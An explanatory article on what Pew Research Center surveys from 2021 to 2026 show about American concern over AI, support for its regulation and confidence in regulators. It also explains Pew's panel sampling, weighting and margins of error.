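# What Pew Research Center surveys show about American attitudes to AI and its regulation

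## How Pew surveys Americans about AI

Pew Research Center is an American polling and research organisation that takes no positions on policy. It is a subsidiary of The Pew Charitable Trusts, its main funder. In 2021 the Center began studying how the public sees and experiences artificial intelligence (AI), work that its senior researcher Brian Kennedy calls a "multiyear effort" in the Center's *Q&A* about it.

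Pew has collected three kinds of evidence. The longest-running comes from a single question, which Pew put to national samples six times between November 2021 and June 2026. It asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew has also asked whether people worry more that the US government will go too far in regulating AI or not far enough, and how much confidence they have that it will regulate AI effectively. In 2024, Pew ran two surveys that shared many questions, one of the general public and one of 1,013 people who work on AI.

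Unease about AI, a wish for more regulation and trust in the regulator are separate opinions. Someone may fear AI and still want the government to leave it alone, or want strict rules but doubt that the federal government can write them. Pew's August 2024 survey is the most useful in the series because it asked the same respondents about all three, and it serves as the worked example below.

### From a postal address to an interview

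Most of Pew's American figures come from the American Trends Panel, a standing group of roughly 10,000 adults who have agreed to take its surveys regularly. Each survey of the panel is called a "wave" and has its own dates, sample and questionnaire. People can't volunteer for the panel because, as Pew explains, those who ask to take polls may differ from those who don't. The country has more than 260 million adults, so the chance of being invited is about 1 in 26,000.

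Since 2018 Pew has recruited its survey panel from a random sample of households in the US Postal Service's file of residential addresses, which covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. Pew mails each household a letter with a small payment, asking the adult with the next birthday to complete a survey. The birthday rule stops the most eager member of the household from answering for everyone else. At the end of the survey, Pew invites that adult to join the panel. Before 2018 Pew recruited by dialling random landline and mobile numbers, but fewer and fewer Americans were answering. It now recruits about once a year, because panelists drop out and the population gains new 18-year-olds and immigrants.

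Most panelists answer on a phone or computer, and each survey takes about 15 minutes. According to Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel*, the Center first mailed paper questionnaires to people without internet access, then from 2016 gave them tablets with data plans, and since mid-2024 has let panelists choose a telephone interview. Pew interviews people only in English or Spanish, which excludes some Asian Americans in particular, and it marks this with an asterisk on its charts. The surveys also exclude people in prison.

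Pew typically sends each wave to only part of the panel, which saves money and spares the panelists. For the wave of 12 to 18 August 2024, it selected 5,961 panelists. It included every Hispanic man, every non-Hispanic Black man and every non-Hispanic Asian adult on the panel to get more precise estimates for those groups, and sampled everyone else at rates meant to match the adult population. The survey firm SSRS ran the fieldwork and paid each respondent between $5 and $15. Online, 5,195 people responded, and another 215 responded by telephone. On the question about concern and excitement, Pew varied whether the more concerned or more excited answer came first, so that the order would not favor either one, and always put "equally concerned and excited" last.

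### Why 91% and 3% are both true

Of the 5,961 panelists in that sample, 5,410 completed the survey, a response rate of 91%. Of the rest, 397 never logged on or never came to the phone, 149 opened the survey or took the call without finishing, and Pew discarded five for careless answering. Yet Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2024) also gives a cumulative response rate of 3%. The 91% describes people who had already joined the panel and stayed on it. The 3% goes back to the original letter (or, for older members, the original phone call) and multiplies together every point at which people fall away:

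0.11 × 0.73 × 0.40 × 0.91 ≈ 0.03

Of every 1,000 people Pew approaches for a recruitment survey, about 110 answer it. If Pew invites all of them to join the panel, about 80 agree, and 32 of those are still active by August 2024. Twenty-nine of the 32 complete the survey wave.

These 29 people may be unusual, since they opened a letter from a pollster, did what it asked and kept doing so for months or years. Pew addresses this mainly by weighting, which means counting some respondents more and others less until the sample matches known features of the population. As an invented example, suppose adults without a college degree are 60% of the population but only 50% of a sample. Each of them then counts as 1.2 people, and each graduate as 0.8. If 55% of the non-graduates and 45% of the graduates are worried about AI, the unweighted figure is 50% and the weighted figure is 51%.

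The real procedure does this on many features at once. Each panelist starts with a base weight that reflects their chance of being recruited. Pew adjusts it to correct for people who refused to join or have left, adjusts it again among those who completed the wave, and trims the most extreme weights so that a few respondents can't swing a result. In August 2024, the targets for age, sex, education, race and region came from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. Other government surveys supplied targets for volunteering and voter registration. The targets for party, religion and frequency of internet use came from a reference survey that Pew runs every year. SSRS's *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey (NPORS)* (2026) explains that this survey accepts answers on paper as well as online or by phone, which should help it reach people whom a mostly online panel misses.

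Weighting on internet use matters a good deal for questions about AI, because a panel that answers almost entirely online could easily include too many heavy internet users, whose views of new technology may well differ from everyone else's. Pew also weights on volunteering, probably because people who volunteer for charities are more willing to answer surveys.

Weighting cannot correct for a difference that nobody has measured. No census counts how many Americans fear AI, so there is no target to weight to. The method assumes that, among people of the same age, education, party and so on, those who join the panel think about AI much as those who ignore the invitation do. If they differ, the resulting bias in a percentage equals the share of people who did not respond times the gap between them and the people who did. With 97% not responding, a 5-point gap that remains after weighting produces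 a bias of almost 5 points. The questions about confidence in government look the most exposed to this, since distrust of institutions is a plausible reason to ignore a survey invitation. A low response rate leaves room for such bias but does not prove that it exists.

Taking part in the panel could also change its members' behavior or attitudes. Someone who answers questions about AI every few months might start reading about it. Pew looked for this effect in 2021 and found little sign of it in news habits, political discussion or party affiliation, though voter registration rose slightly after people joined. Pew did not test for changes in attitudes to technology.

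Pew's surveys are more reliable for tracking changes in opinion than for measuring its exact level. If the panel always overstates worry about AI by, say, 3 points, the error cancels out when one wave is subtracted from another. This only works if the method stays the same, and it has changed somewhat. SSRS took over the panel from Ipsos in 2024, and telephone interviews began the same year. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) shows that by June 2026 the weighting also included turnout and vote choice in the 2024 presidential election, with respondents' claims to have voted checked against a national voter registry. Changes like these could move a result slightly without anyone changing their mind.

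### The margin of error

Even a perfect random sample in which everybody answers will miss the true figure by a little, through luck in who was drawn. The margin of error puts a size on that luck. For a simple random sample of n people, the margin at 95% confidence on a share p is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The margin of error is widest when the share giving an answer, p, is one half. It is then 0.98/√n, where n is the number of respondents, and Pew reports this maximum. For 5,410 people, it is 0.98/73.6 = 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points. The margin for a share near 10% is about three-fifths as wide.

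Pew reports a margin of error of 1.6 points for August 2024, 0.3 points more than the formula for a simple random sample gives. The difference comes from weighting and the sample design. When some respondents count for more than others, the result is less precise than the number of respondents suggests. A simple random sample of about 3,750 people would have the same 1.6-point margin, and that number is called the "effective sample size". *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) publishes the effective sample size for one small group, people who had heard nothing at all about AI. The group had 127 respondents but an effective sample size of 97 after weighting, so its margin was 10.0 points instead of the 8.7 the simple formula would give.

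A bigger sample is therefore not always more precise. The November 2021 wave had 10,260 respondents, nearly twice as many as August 2024, but Rainie, Funk and colleagues (2022), in *Methodology*, report the same margin of error, 1.6 points. The simple formula would have given about 1.0. This is probably because Pew surveyed its whole active panel in 2021, which was less representative of the country and needed heavier weighting than the sample it selected in 2024.

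To compare two independent waves, with margins m₁ and m₂, the margin on the change between them is

√(m₁² + m₂²)

The margins of error for the August 2024 and June 2026 surveys, 1.6 and 1.8 points, combine to give a margin of √(2.56 + 3.24) = 2.4 points for the change between them. The share of adults expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% to 71% between those surveys, which is far more than sampling error would explain. A 2-point change would have been within the margin.

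Pew's waves are not fully independent, because they draw on the same panel and some people answer more than one. Since people tend to give similar answers from one year to the next, this overlap should make the true margin of error on a change slightly smaller than the formula gives. The formula also works for two separate groups within one wave. In February 2026 the margins were 2.3 points for Republicans and 2.2 for Democrats (Pew counts independents who lean toward a party with that party), so a gap between them must exceed about 3.2 points to fall outside the margin of error. The margin was larger for younger adults, at 4.3 points for the 723 respondents under 30.

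All of this accounts only for random sampling error, not for the bias discussed above or the possibility that respondents have different things in mind when asked about AI. When Gottfried and colleagues asked people what technology AI first brings to mind, about three in ten named chatbots and about one in ten named robots or science fiction.

### What Pew asked before 2021

Pew had polled Americans on related subjects before it began the current series. For *Automation in Everyday Life* (Smith and Anderson, 2017), it asked 4,135 adults in May 2017 about four scenarios: driverless vehicles, robot caregivers for the elderly, computer programs that choose whom to hire, and a future in which machines do many human jobs. The last scenario worried 72% of respondents, and 33% were enthusiastic about it. The figures add up to more than 100% because Pew asked about worry and enthusiasm separately,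 so people could report both.

A year later, Smith (2018), in *Public Attitudes Toward Computer Algorithms*, asked 4,594 adults about programs that score consumers' finances, assess prisoners up for parole, screen résumés and analyse videos of job interviews. Respondents judged whether each was fair, effective and acceptable. More of them called the finance score unacceptable (68%) than any other program.

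In July and August 2018, Pew and Elon University also canvassed experts online about the years up to 2030 (Pew Research Center, *About this canvassing of experts*, 2018). The 979 people who answered included researchers, business leaders and activists (Pew Research Center, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humans*, 2018). The headline result was that 37% did not expect AI to leave most people better off, as Kelleher reported for *Fortune* (*37% of Tech Experts Worry Artificial Intelligence Will Make Humanity Worse*, 2018).

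The 72% from 2017 can't be compared directly with Pew's later figures, so it doesn't show that Americans were once far more worried about AI than they are now. It measures worry about one imagined future, on its own scale, while the question Pew has used since 2021 asks people to weigh concern against excitement about AI in general. The 2018 survey differs from both because it asked people to judge particular programs. The canvass was not a random sample of any group, and it differed from the 2024 expert survey in both its question and how it found participants.

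### The main waves, 2021 to 2026

*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) is the latest report on the concern-excitement question. The dates of all six surveys that asked it are in *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (Pew Research Center, 2026), the topline for the latest survey. A topline is the document in which Pew publishes exact question wording and overall results. The regulation questions from August 2024 are in *Topline* (Pew Research Center, 2025). The 2023 sample size comes from Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2023), and the 2025 sample size comes from its *Methodology* for the June 2025 wave.

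| Dates | Adults | Main questions on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 10,260 | Concern-excitement, in a slightly different wording; whose views AI designers take into account |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 11,004 | Concern-excitement; awareness of AI; how often people think they interact with it |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 11,201 | Concern-excitement; awareness of AI |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 5,410 | Concern-excitement; jobs; too far or not far enough; confidence in government and in companies |
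| 9–15 June 2025 | 5,023 | Concern-excitement |
| 17–23 February 2026 | 5,119 | Chatbot use; AI's effect on society; pace of progress; confidence in government and in companies |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 3,488 | Concern-excitement; jobs |

The table leaves out the expert survey from the 2024 pair because it did not use the panel. The survey ran online from 14 August to 31 October 2024. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* reports its results unweighted because nobody knows the make-up of the AI profession well enough to weight the results to match it.

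## Concern and excitement about AI, 2021 to 2026

Pew's concern-excitement question asks how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel overall. They can choose more concern than excitement, more excitement than concern, or equal amounts of both. These are the results from Pew Research Center's latest topline:

| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
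|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI rose 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023 and has barely changed since. Over those eight months, the share who were equally concerned and excited fell 10 points, and the share who were more excited fell 5. Most of the net increase in concern therefore came from the middle group, though some people may have moved from excited to the middle while others moved from the middle to concerned.

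Pew worded the question slightly differently in 2021. It first told respondents that AI programs "learn tasks that humans typically do", such as recognizing speech or pictures, and then asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs". Concern was only one percentage point higher a year later, when Pew left out the explanation, so the change in wording probably made little difference, although it could have hidden a small real shift.

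People who chose the middle answer, equal concern and excitement, can be counted with either side. In June 2026, 89% of adults felt at least as much concern as excitement (52% plus 37%), and 46% felt at least as much excitement as concern (37% plus 9%). In 2021 those figures were 82% and 63%, so the first has risen by 7 points while the second has fallen by 17. Some people in the middle may have no opinion, because the question has no "not sure" option. In 2023, Pew offered that option when it asked whether AI helps or hurts in eight particular uses, and between 35% and 49% of respondents chose it, depending on the use.

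The question also measures whether people feel more concern or more excitement, not how strongly they feel either. Someone mildly uneasy about AI gives the same answer as someone terrified of it, and someone both very hopeful and very afraid gives the same middle answer as someone who doesn't care. Pew doesn't ask here how AI ranks against inflation or crime, so the 52% can't show that half the country wants politicians to make AI a priority.

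Americans are more worried about AI than people in most of the other countries Pew has surveyed. Tech Brew (2025) reported that across 25 countries, a median of 34% of people were more concerned than excited and a median of 42% felt both equally. These medians are not weighted by population. In June 2025, 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited.

### What happened in 2023

The jump is far too large to be luck in who was sampled. The surveys on either side of it each had about 11,000 respondents. Suppose that each had a margin of error of 1.6 points, as the similarly sized 2021 survey did. The margin on the change is then

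√(1.6² + 1.6²) = 2.3 points

and the actual rise was six times that. The rise from 50% to 52% between June 2025 and June 2026 is another matter. The margin was 1.6 points in 2025, according to the news site Mahoning Matters, and 1.8 points in 2026, so the margin on the change is √(1.6² + 1.8²) = 2.4 points. A 2-point rise may be chance.

A change of method doesn't explain the jump either. Pew used the same wording in December 2022 and August 2023, and conducted both surveys entirely online. It added telephone interviews only in 2024, and they are too few to matter much. In June 2026, 126 of 3,488 respondents answered by phone, according to EMARKETER's *Consumers Want Healthcare Providers to Disclose AI Use* (2026). Even if their answers differed from everyone else's by 20 points, the total would move by only about 0.7 points before weighting. Three later surveys with different questionnaires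 all found concern at about the same level, which is evidence against the possibility that earlier questions in the 2023 survey put people in a worried mood.

Concern may have risen because more people had heard of AI, if hearing about it makes people worry. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share who had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 33% in August 2023, while the share who had heard nothing fell from 15% to 10%.

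However, concern also rose among people with the same level of awareness. Among those who had heard a lot about AI, it rose 16 points, from 31% to 47%, according to Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life*. Among those who had heard a little, it rose 19 points, from about 39% to 58%. In both surveys, people who had heard a lot were less worried than those who had heard a little, so an increase in the share who had heard a lot should, if anything, have lowered overall concern.

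A rough calculation shows by how much. For the December 2022 total to come to 38%, concern among people who had heard nothing must have been about 46%. Now keep each group's concern at its December 2022 level and change only the sizes of the groups, to those of August 2023:

(0.33 × 31 + 0.56 × 39 + 0.10 × 46) / 0.99 ≈ 37%

The calculation divides by 0.99 because the rounded shares add up to 99%. Wider awareness alone would have lowered concern from 38% to 37%, but concern rose to 52%. Awareness kept growing afterwards, with 47% of adults having heard a lot about AI by June 2025, but concern did not rise further. News coverage could still have caused the earlier increase, because someone who answered "a little" in both surveys may have heard much more alarming things by the second.

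The obvious candidate to explain the rise is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, twelve days before Pew's December survey began. Gottfried and colleagues found that only 18% of Americans had ever used it by the following summer. If only users had changed their minds, nearly eight in ten of them would have had to become mostly concerned to produce a 14-point rise. Much of the change almost certainly came from people who had only heard or read about the technology.

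But ChatGPT wasn't the only AI news of those months. In March 2023, for example, thousands of people, including prominent AI researchers, signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Pew didn't ask people why they had become more concerned, and it had no comparison group that had missed ChatGPT's arrival. The timing is consistent with ChatGPT having raised concern, but these figures can't show much more than that.

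### Young and old, Democrats and Republicans

The total has been flat since 2023 partly because large changes have cancelled out. McClain and Park give the share of each age group that was more concerned than excited:

| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
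| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Concern among adults under 30 rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, the first time it had reached a majority. Excitement in this group has fallen from 25% in 2021 to 11%. Among people aged 50 to 64, concern fell from 59% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. The oldest adults were 19 points more likely than the youngest to be mostly concerned in 2023, but by 2026 the gap had narrowed to 4 points.

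Results for a single age group are less precise than those for all adults. The margin of error for under-30s was 4.3 points in February 2026 and probably a little over 5 in the smaller June sample. The 13-point rise since 2023 is well outside the margin of error for a change between two surveys, but the 8-point rise in the latest year is only just outside it.

The under-30 group also changed between 2023 and 2026, as about a quarter of its members turned 30 and new 18-year-olds replaced them. For this turnover alone to produce a 13-point rise in concern, the newcomers would have to be some 50 points more concerned than the people who left. Most of the rise must therefore come from young people changing their minds.

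The parties have also converged. Republicans had been the more worried party since the series began, and in 2023 the gap was about 13 points. Concern among Democrats rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in June 2025, according to *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025). Over the last two of those years, concern among Republicans fell by 9 points, to 50%.

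The change of president in January 2025 may have contributed to this, because the parties also swapped places on confidence in the government as a regulator of AI. It can't explain most of the movement among Democrats, because 15 points of their 20-point shift came between the 2021 and 2023 surveys. McClain and Park gave no party breakdown for June 2026, so it is unclear whether the parties have stayed level.

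The best recent evidence on how men and women differ comes from other questions, which Pew asked in February 2026. In Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026), 43% of women and 36% of men expected AI's impact on society over the next 20 years to be negative, while 11% of women and 22% of men expected it to be positive. Men were about evenly split on whether AI would harm or benefit their own lives, while women were roughly twice as likely to expect harm as benefit.

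Lack of experience with AI doesn't seem to account for the difference. In 2024, 39% of men and 28% of women had used a chatbot, but by February 2026 the figures were nearly equal, at 50% of men and 47% of women. Men still used chatbots more often, with 27% using them daily compared with 20% of women.

### More use and more pessimism

Concern about AI held steady as chatbot use rose from 33% of adults in August 2024 to 49% in February 2026 and 51% in Pew's June 2026 survey. In 2024 Pew asked people who had heard at least a little about chatbots whether they had "ever used" one, but in 2026 it asked everyone whether they "ever use" one. The newer wording should, if anything, produce a lower figure, because someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up could say yes to the old question and no to the new one. The growth is therefore probably real, and may be somewhat larger than the measured increase.

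Adults under 30 use chatbots more than the oldest adults do, and they are also more pessimistic about AI. In Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026), 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots, compared with 23% of those 65 and over. Among the under-30s, 48% expected AI to harm society and 14% expected it to do good. Among those 65 and over, 35% expected harm and 21% weren't sure. Because these figures compare age groups rather than individuals, they don't show that using chatbots makes people worried. The most worried young adults could be the ones who avoid chatbots.

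Fear of job losses is a plausible reason for young people's growing concern about AI. Between August 2024 and June 2026, the share of under-30s expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73%, and their overall concern about AI rose by 16 points. Among all adults, the share expecting fewer jobs rose by 7 points, to 71%, while only 5% expected more jobs in each survey.

This explanation fits people aged 50 to 64 less well. The share of them expecting job losses also rose slightly, from 69% to 72%, but their concern about AI fell by 9 points. Perhaps people near retirement can expect AI to destroy jobs without fearing for their own, though Pew's question doesn't separate the two.

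In February 2026, 40% of all American adults told Pew that AI would have a negative impact on society over the next 20 years, while 16% expected a positive impact. Another 31% expected equal amounts of good and harm, and 13% weren't sure. People were less pessimistic about AI's impact on their own lives, with 31% expecting harm and 23% expecting benefit. These figures can't be used to extend a trend from Pew's 2024 survey, because that survey asked about AI's impact on "the U.S." rather than on society. Some people may well think that AI will be good for the American economy or American power but bad for society.

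In the same survey, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly, while 71% thought AI would make their personal information less secure.

In June 2025, Kennedy and colleagues asked about risks and benefits separately, and 57% of adults rated AI's risks to society as high, while 25% rated its benefits as high. When those who rated the risks as high explained why in their own words, their most common worry was that AI would weaken human skills and connections. Answers to the multiple-choice questions were similar. For thinking creatively, 53% thought AI would make people worse and 16% thought it would make them better, and for forming meaningful relationships, the figures were 50% for worse and 5% for better.

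### Which uses people accept

People who are uneasy about AI in general can still welcome it for particular tasks. In the June 2025 survey, half the respondents were more concerned than excited about AI, but 74% thought it should play at least a small role in forecasting the weather, 70% in catching financial crime, and 66% in developing new medicines. The share fell to 46% for giving people mental health support. About two-thirds wanted AI to have no role in judging whether two people could fall in love, and 73% wanted it to have no role in advising people about their faith in God.

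These figures include people who would accept only a small role for AI. No more than about a third of adults wanted AI to have a big role in any area Pew asked about. Similarly, 73% were willing to let AI help with their daily activities at least a little, but only 13% would let it help a lot.

Americans' openness to AI in healthcare depends on the task and on whether a human reviews the result. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) draws on the same June 2026 survey that found 52% more concerned than excited about AI. Pew asked about eight tasks and let people choose between AI working alone, AI with a human making the final review, and no AI at all. For translating for a patient, 78% were open to AI, but only 26% accepted it working alone. For decisions on insurance claims, 46% wanted no AI involvement and 5% would let AI decide by itself.

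Respondents were also less comfortable when Pew asked about their own care. In 2026, 60% would be uncomfortable with AI helping with things like their diagnosis and treatment, and 30% would be comfortable. In December 2022, 60% were also uncomfortable and 39% were comfortable, as IT-Online reported at the time. So this worry was already widespread before general concern about AI rose sharply, and it has not grown with it. The fall in comfort from 39% to 30% is harder to interpret. The two answers added up to 99% in 2022 and only 90% in 2026, probably because the later survey offered a "not sure" option.

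Opinion on whether AI will improve patients' health has hardly changed overall since 2022. In 2026, 37% expected better outcomes and 36% expected worse ones. But younger and older adults again moved in opposite directions. The share of under-30s expecting worse outcomes rose from 29% to 45%, while the share of over-65s expecting better ones rose by 8 points to 42%. Among upper-income adults, 55% expected better outcomes, compared with a quarter of lower-income adults.

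Whether people want to be told about AI use also depends on the task. In the June 2026 survey, 81% thought a healthcare provider should tell them if it was using AI to make a diagnosis, but 56% wanted to know if it was using AI to schedule an appointment. Just 16% said that, to their knowledge, a provider had used AI in their care, and 46% weren't sure. While 63% wanted more say over the use of AI in their care, 21% were comfortable with the say they had.

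## What Americans tell Pew about regulating AI

In July 2023 and August 2024, far more Americans told Pew they worried about too little regulation of AI than about too much. Most also doubted that the government could regulate AI effectively, and that doubt had grown by February 2026.

### Too far or not far enough

Pew surveyed 5,057 adults from 17 to 23 July 2023 and asked only the 3,813 who had heard at least a little about ChatGPT, "As chatbots like ChatGPT become more widespread, which is your greater concern?" (Pew Research Center, 2023). In this group, 67% were more concerned that government would not go far enough in regulating chatbots, and 31% that it would go too far. Pew offered no "not sure" option. Because 27% of adults had heard nothing about ChatGPT, those who chose "not far enough" made up about half of all adults (0.67 × 0.73 ≈ 0.49).

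Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT's Reach Limited Among U.S. Adults, Pew Research Shows* reported this as 67% who "want more government regulation of chatbots". That leaves out who answered the question and presents a worry as a demand. Pew itself originally misidentified the respondents as employed adults in the chart for *Most Americans haven't used ChatGPT*, and corrected it that October.

From 12 to 18 August 2024, Pew asked all 5,410 adults in its survey whether they were more concerned that the U.S. government would go too far in regulating the use of AI or not go far enough. In the topline (Pew Research Center, 2025), 58% chose "not far enough", 21% "too far" and 21% "not sure". *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 64% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans chose "not far enough". Its text gives the share of unsure adults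 as 16%, but in the topline that is the figure for AI experts.

We can't tell from the 2023 and 2024 surveys whether Americans' support for regulation changed. The share choosing "not far enough" fell from 67% to 58%, but in 2024 Pew asked about AI instead of chatbots, included people who had never heard of ChatGPT, and added a "not sure" option. Among only those who picked one of the two worries, the share rose from 68% (67 out of 98) to 73% (58 out of 79), but nobody knows how the 21% who were unsure in 2024 would have answered if Pew had made them choose.

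Pew doesn't appear to have published a newer result for the "too far or not far enough" question. The question is missing from the toplines for February and June 2026, but both note that Pew has held some questions back. In the February topline from Pew Research Center (2026), that note comes just before the questions about confidence in government and companies. The "too far or not far enough" question was in the same place in 2024, so Pew may have asked it again.

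The 58% dates from before Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025. A newer result could look quite different, because the answer depends partly on what people expect the government to do. Someone who wants a few modest rules but expects none would choose "not far enough". If a new government then wrote those rules, the same person might switch to "too far" for fear of what came next, while still wanting the same amount of regulation.

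In August 2024, 58% of adults worried more about too little regulation of AI than too much, while 51% were more concerned than excited about AI. At least 7% therefore worried about lax regulation without being mostly concerned about the technology, so unease about AI doesn't fully explain the worry about regulation. In the same survey, 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Since 58% and 62% add up to 120%, at least 20% of adults must have held both opinions. These opinions are compatible, since a person may expect too little regulation because they doubt the government's ability to regulate.

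### Confidence in government and in companies

Pew's confidence questions ask how much confidence people have in the US government "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence (AI) effectively" and in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly". Pew used the same wording and the same answers in August 2024 and in February 2026, when it surveyed 5,119 adults:

| | A great deal | Quite a bit | Some | Not too much | None | Not sure |
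|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government, 2024 | 2% | 5% | 22% | 41% | 21% | 9% |
| Government, 2026 | 1% | 4% | 20% | 41% | 26% | 7% |
| Companies, 2024 | 2% | 6% | 24% | 39% | 20% | 8% |
| Companies, 2026 | 2% | 6% | 25% | 38% | 21% | 6% |

The share of Americans with "not too much" or no confidence in the government rose from 62% to 67%. The rise is probably real, because it is larger than the 2.3-point margin of error on the change. The share answering "none" grew by 5 points, and the share answering "not too much" stayed the same. For companies, the combined share was 59% both times.

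Opinion shifted much more within each party than in these totals. Gottfried and colleagues report that the share of Republicans lacking confidence in the government fell from 70% to 61%, while the share of Democrats rose from 54% to 74%. The share lacking confidence in companies was almost the same in both parties in 2024, at 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats. By 2026, it was 53% of Republicans and 65% of Democrats.

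Between the two surveys, the presidency passed from Joe Biden, a Democrat, to Trump, a Republican. That probably explains most of the reversal on government, since confidence rose among Republicans when their party won the White House and fell among Democrats when theirs left. Growing unease about AI is a poor explanation, because general concern among Democrats rose by only 5 points between 2023 and 2025.

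Still, Pew has just one survey from before the change of president and one from after it, so it can't separate the effect of the president's party from the effect of his policies. Trump at first favored light regulation of AI. A Democrat who wanted strict rules might have lost confidence for that reason, and would have under a Democratic president with the same policy. Confidence in companies also shifted by 6 or 7 points in each party, in the same direction as confidence in the government, although the companies did not change hands in January 2025. Perhaps people came to see the AI companies as allies of the administration, or perhaps the parties were already moving apart on AI for other reasons.

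Confidence is low overall, even among supporters of the party in power. In 2024, 54% of Democrats lacked confidence in the government, as did 61% of Republicans in 2026.

### Trust in the US, the EU and China

Americans appear much more trusting in their answers to a different Pew question. From 24 to 30 March 2025, Pew asked 3,605 adults how much they trusted the US, the European Union and China to regulate AI effectively. Anderson and Bishop report that 44% trusted the US a lot or some, while 47% had little or no trust in it. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to trust the US (54% to 36%).

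By contrast, more Democrats than Republicans trusted the European Union to regulate AI (54% versus a third). Democrats also trusted the EU, which had already passed a broad law on AI, more than they trusted their own country. Large majorities of both Republicans (81%) and Democrats (73%) distrusted China to regulate AI.

The 44% who trusted the US is not directly comparable with the 2024 and 2026 results for confidence in the government. Part of the difference comes from how Pew groups the answers. It counts "some" trust as trust, but its headline figure for people who lack confidence excludes those with "some" confidence. Even adding "some" to the two higher answers on the confidence question gives only 29% in 2024 and 25% in 2026, far below 44%.

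The answer scales may explain some of the remaining gap. "Some" was the second-highest answer on the trust question but the middle of five on the confidence question, so a person with one opinion might answer the two questions differently. The trust question also asked about "the U.S.", not "the U.S. government", so people may have thought of states and courts as well as Washington. They rated the US alongside the EU and China, which may have made it look better by comparison. Pew also asked about trust two months into a new presidency, when Republicans may have been especially hopeful.

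Other pollsters' results differ too. According to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 36% of voters in a January 2026 Fox News poll were confident that the federal government could regulate AI properly, down from 39% in 2023. The share of Americans who trust the government on AI depends heavily on the question's wording. The party gap is more consistent, as both Pew questions have shown Republicans to be more trusting than Democrats since Trump took office.

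### Pace and American leadership

In February 2026, 63% of adults told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right and 16% weren't sure. In the Fox News poll a month earlier, 59% thought AI was moving too quickly. The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, found a similar share, 64%, in a survey of 2,140 adults on 24 to 28 September (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The figure was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans.

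Many Americans also want the US to lead in AI. In the June 2026 survey, 22% said it was extremely important for the US to be "the world's leader" in developing AI, 21% said very important, 34% said somewhat important and 22% said not too or not at all important (Pew Research Center, 2026, *What Americans think about the global AI race*). Far more people thought China was ahead (36%) than thought the US was (12%).

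A person can want AI to slow down and still want the US to lead, for example by preferring that every country go slower with the US in front. In Pew's surveys, 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, and 77% thought American leadership was at least somewhat important. If opinion stayed about the same between February and June, at least 40% held both views, because the two figures exceed 100% by 40 points. The same calculation gives a minimum of only 6% for adults who thought AI was advancing too quickly and called American leadership extremely or very important.

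The two wishes conflict if slowing down would hand the lead to China. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports that Trump objects to a slowdown for this reason. Pew hasn't asked people which wish they would give up. In the AP-NORC survey, about eight in ten adults rated keeping AI under human control as an extremely or very important goal for the government, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China. This suggests that many would put control first, though respondents rated each goal separately and didn't have to choose between them.

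The disagreement is partly partisan. Republicans were much more likely than Democrats to call American leadership extremely or very important (54% compared with 34%), and in the AP-NORC survey they were less likely to think AI was developing too quickly. Opinions on leadership differed even more by age, with 56% of people aged 65 and over calling it extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30.

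### From poll answers to legislation

Two researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center have argued that polls like these matter politically. Commenting on the center's own survey, research analyst Shawn Patterson Jr. said that "the demand for regulation is not a partisan issue", according to the Miami Herald's *The government hasn't done enough to regulate AI*. Political scientist Matt Levendusky saw "real potential rewards to either party" if it could persuade the public that it had the right approach.

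Pew's main questions about regulating AI don't mention a specific law. "Regulation" could mean penalties for using AI to impersonate people, limits on the use of personal data, or a license requirement for training the most powerful models. Someone could want one of these and oppose the others. Even people who agree that there should be more regulation may disagree about who should write it. In early 2026, 52% of adults told Annenberg that the federal government should take the lead, 15% preferred the states and 33% weren't sure. In the summer of 2025, Tech Brew reported, 99 senators voted down a moratorium that would have restricted states' ability to regulate AI. A person worried about lax regulation might have opposed the moratorium because it removed state rules, or supported it in the hope of a single national law. Pew's figures can't show which view was more common.

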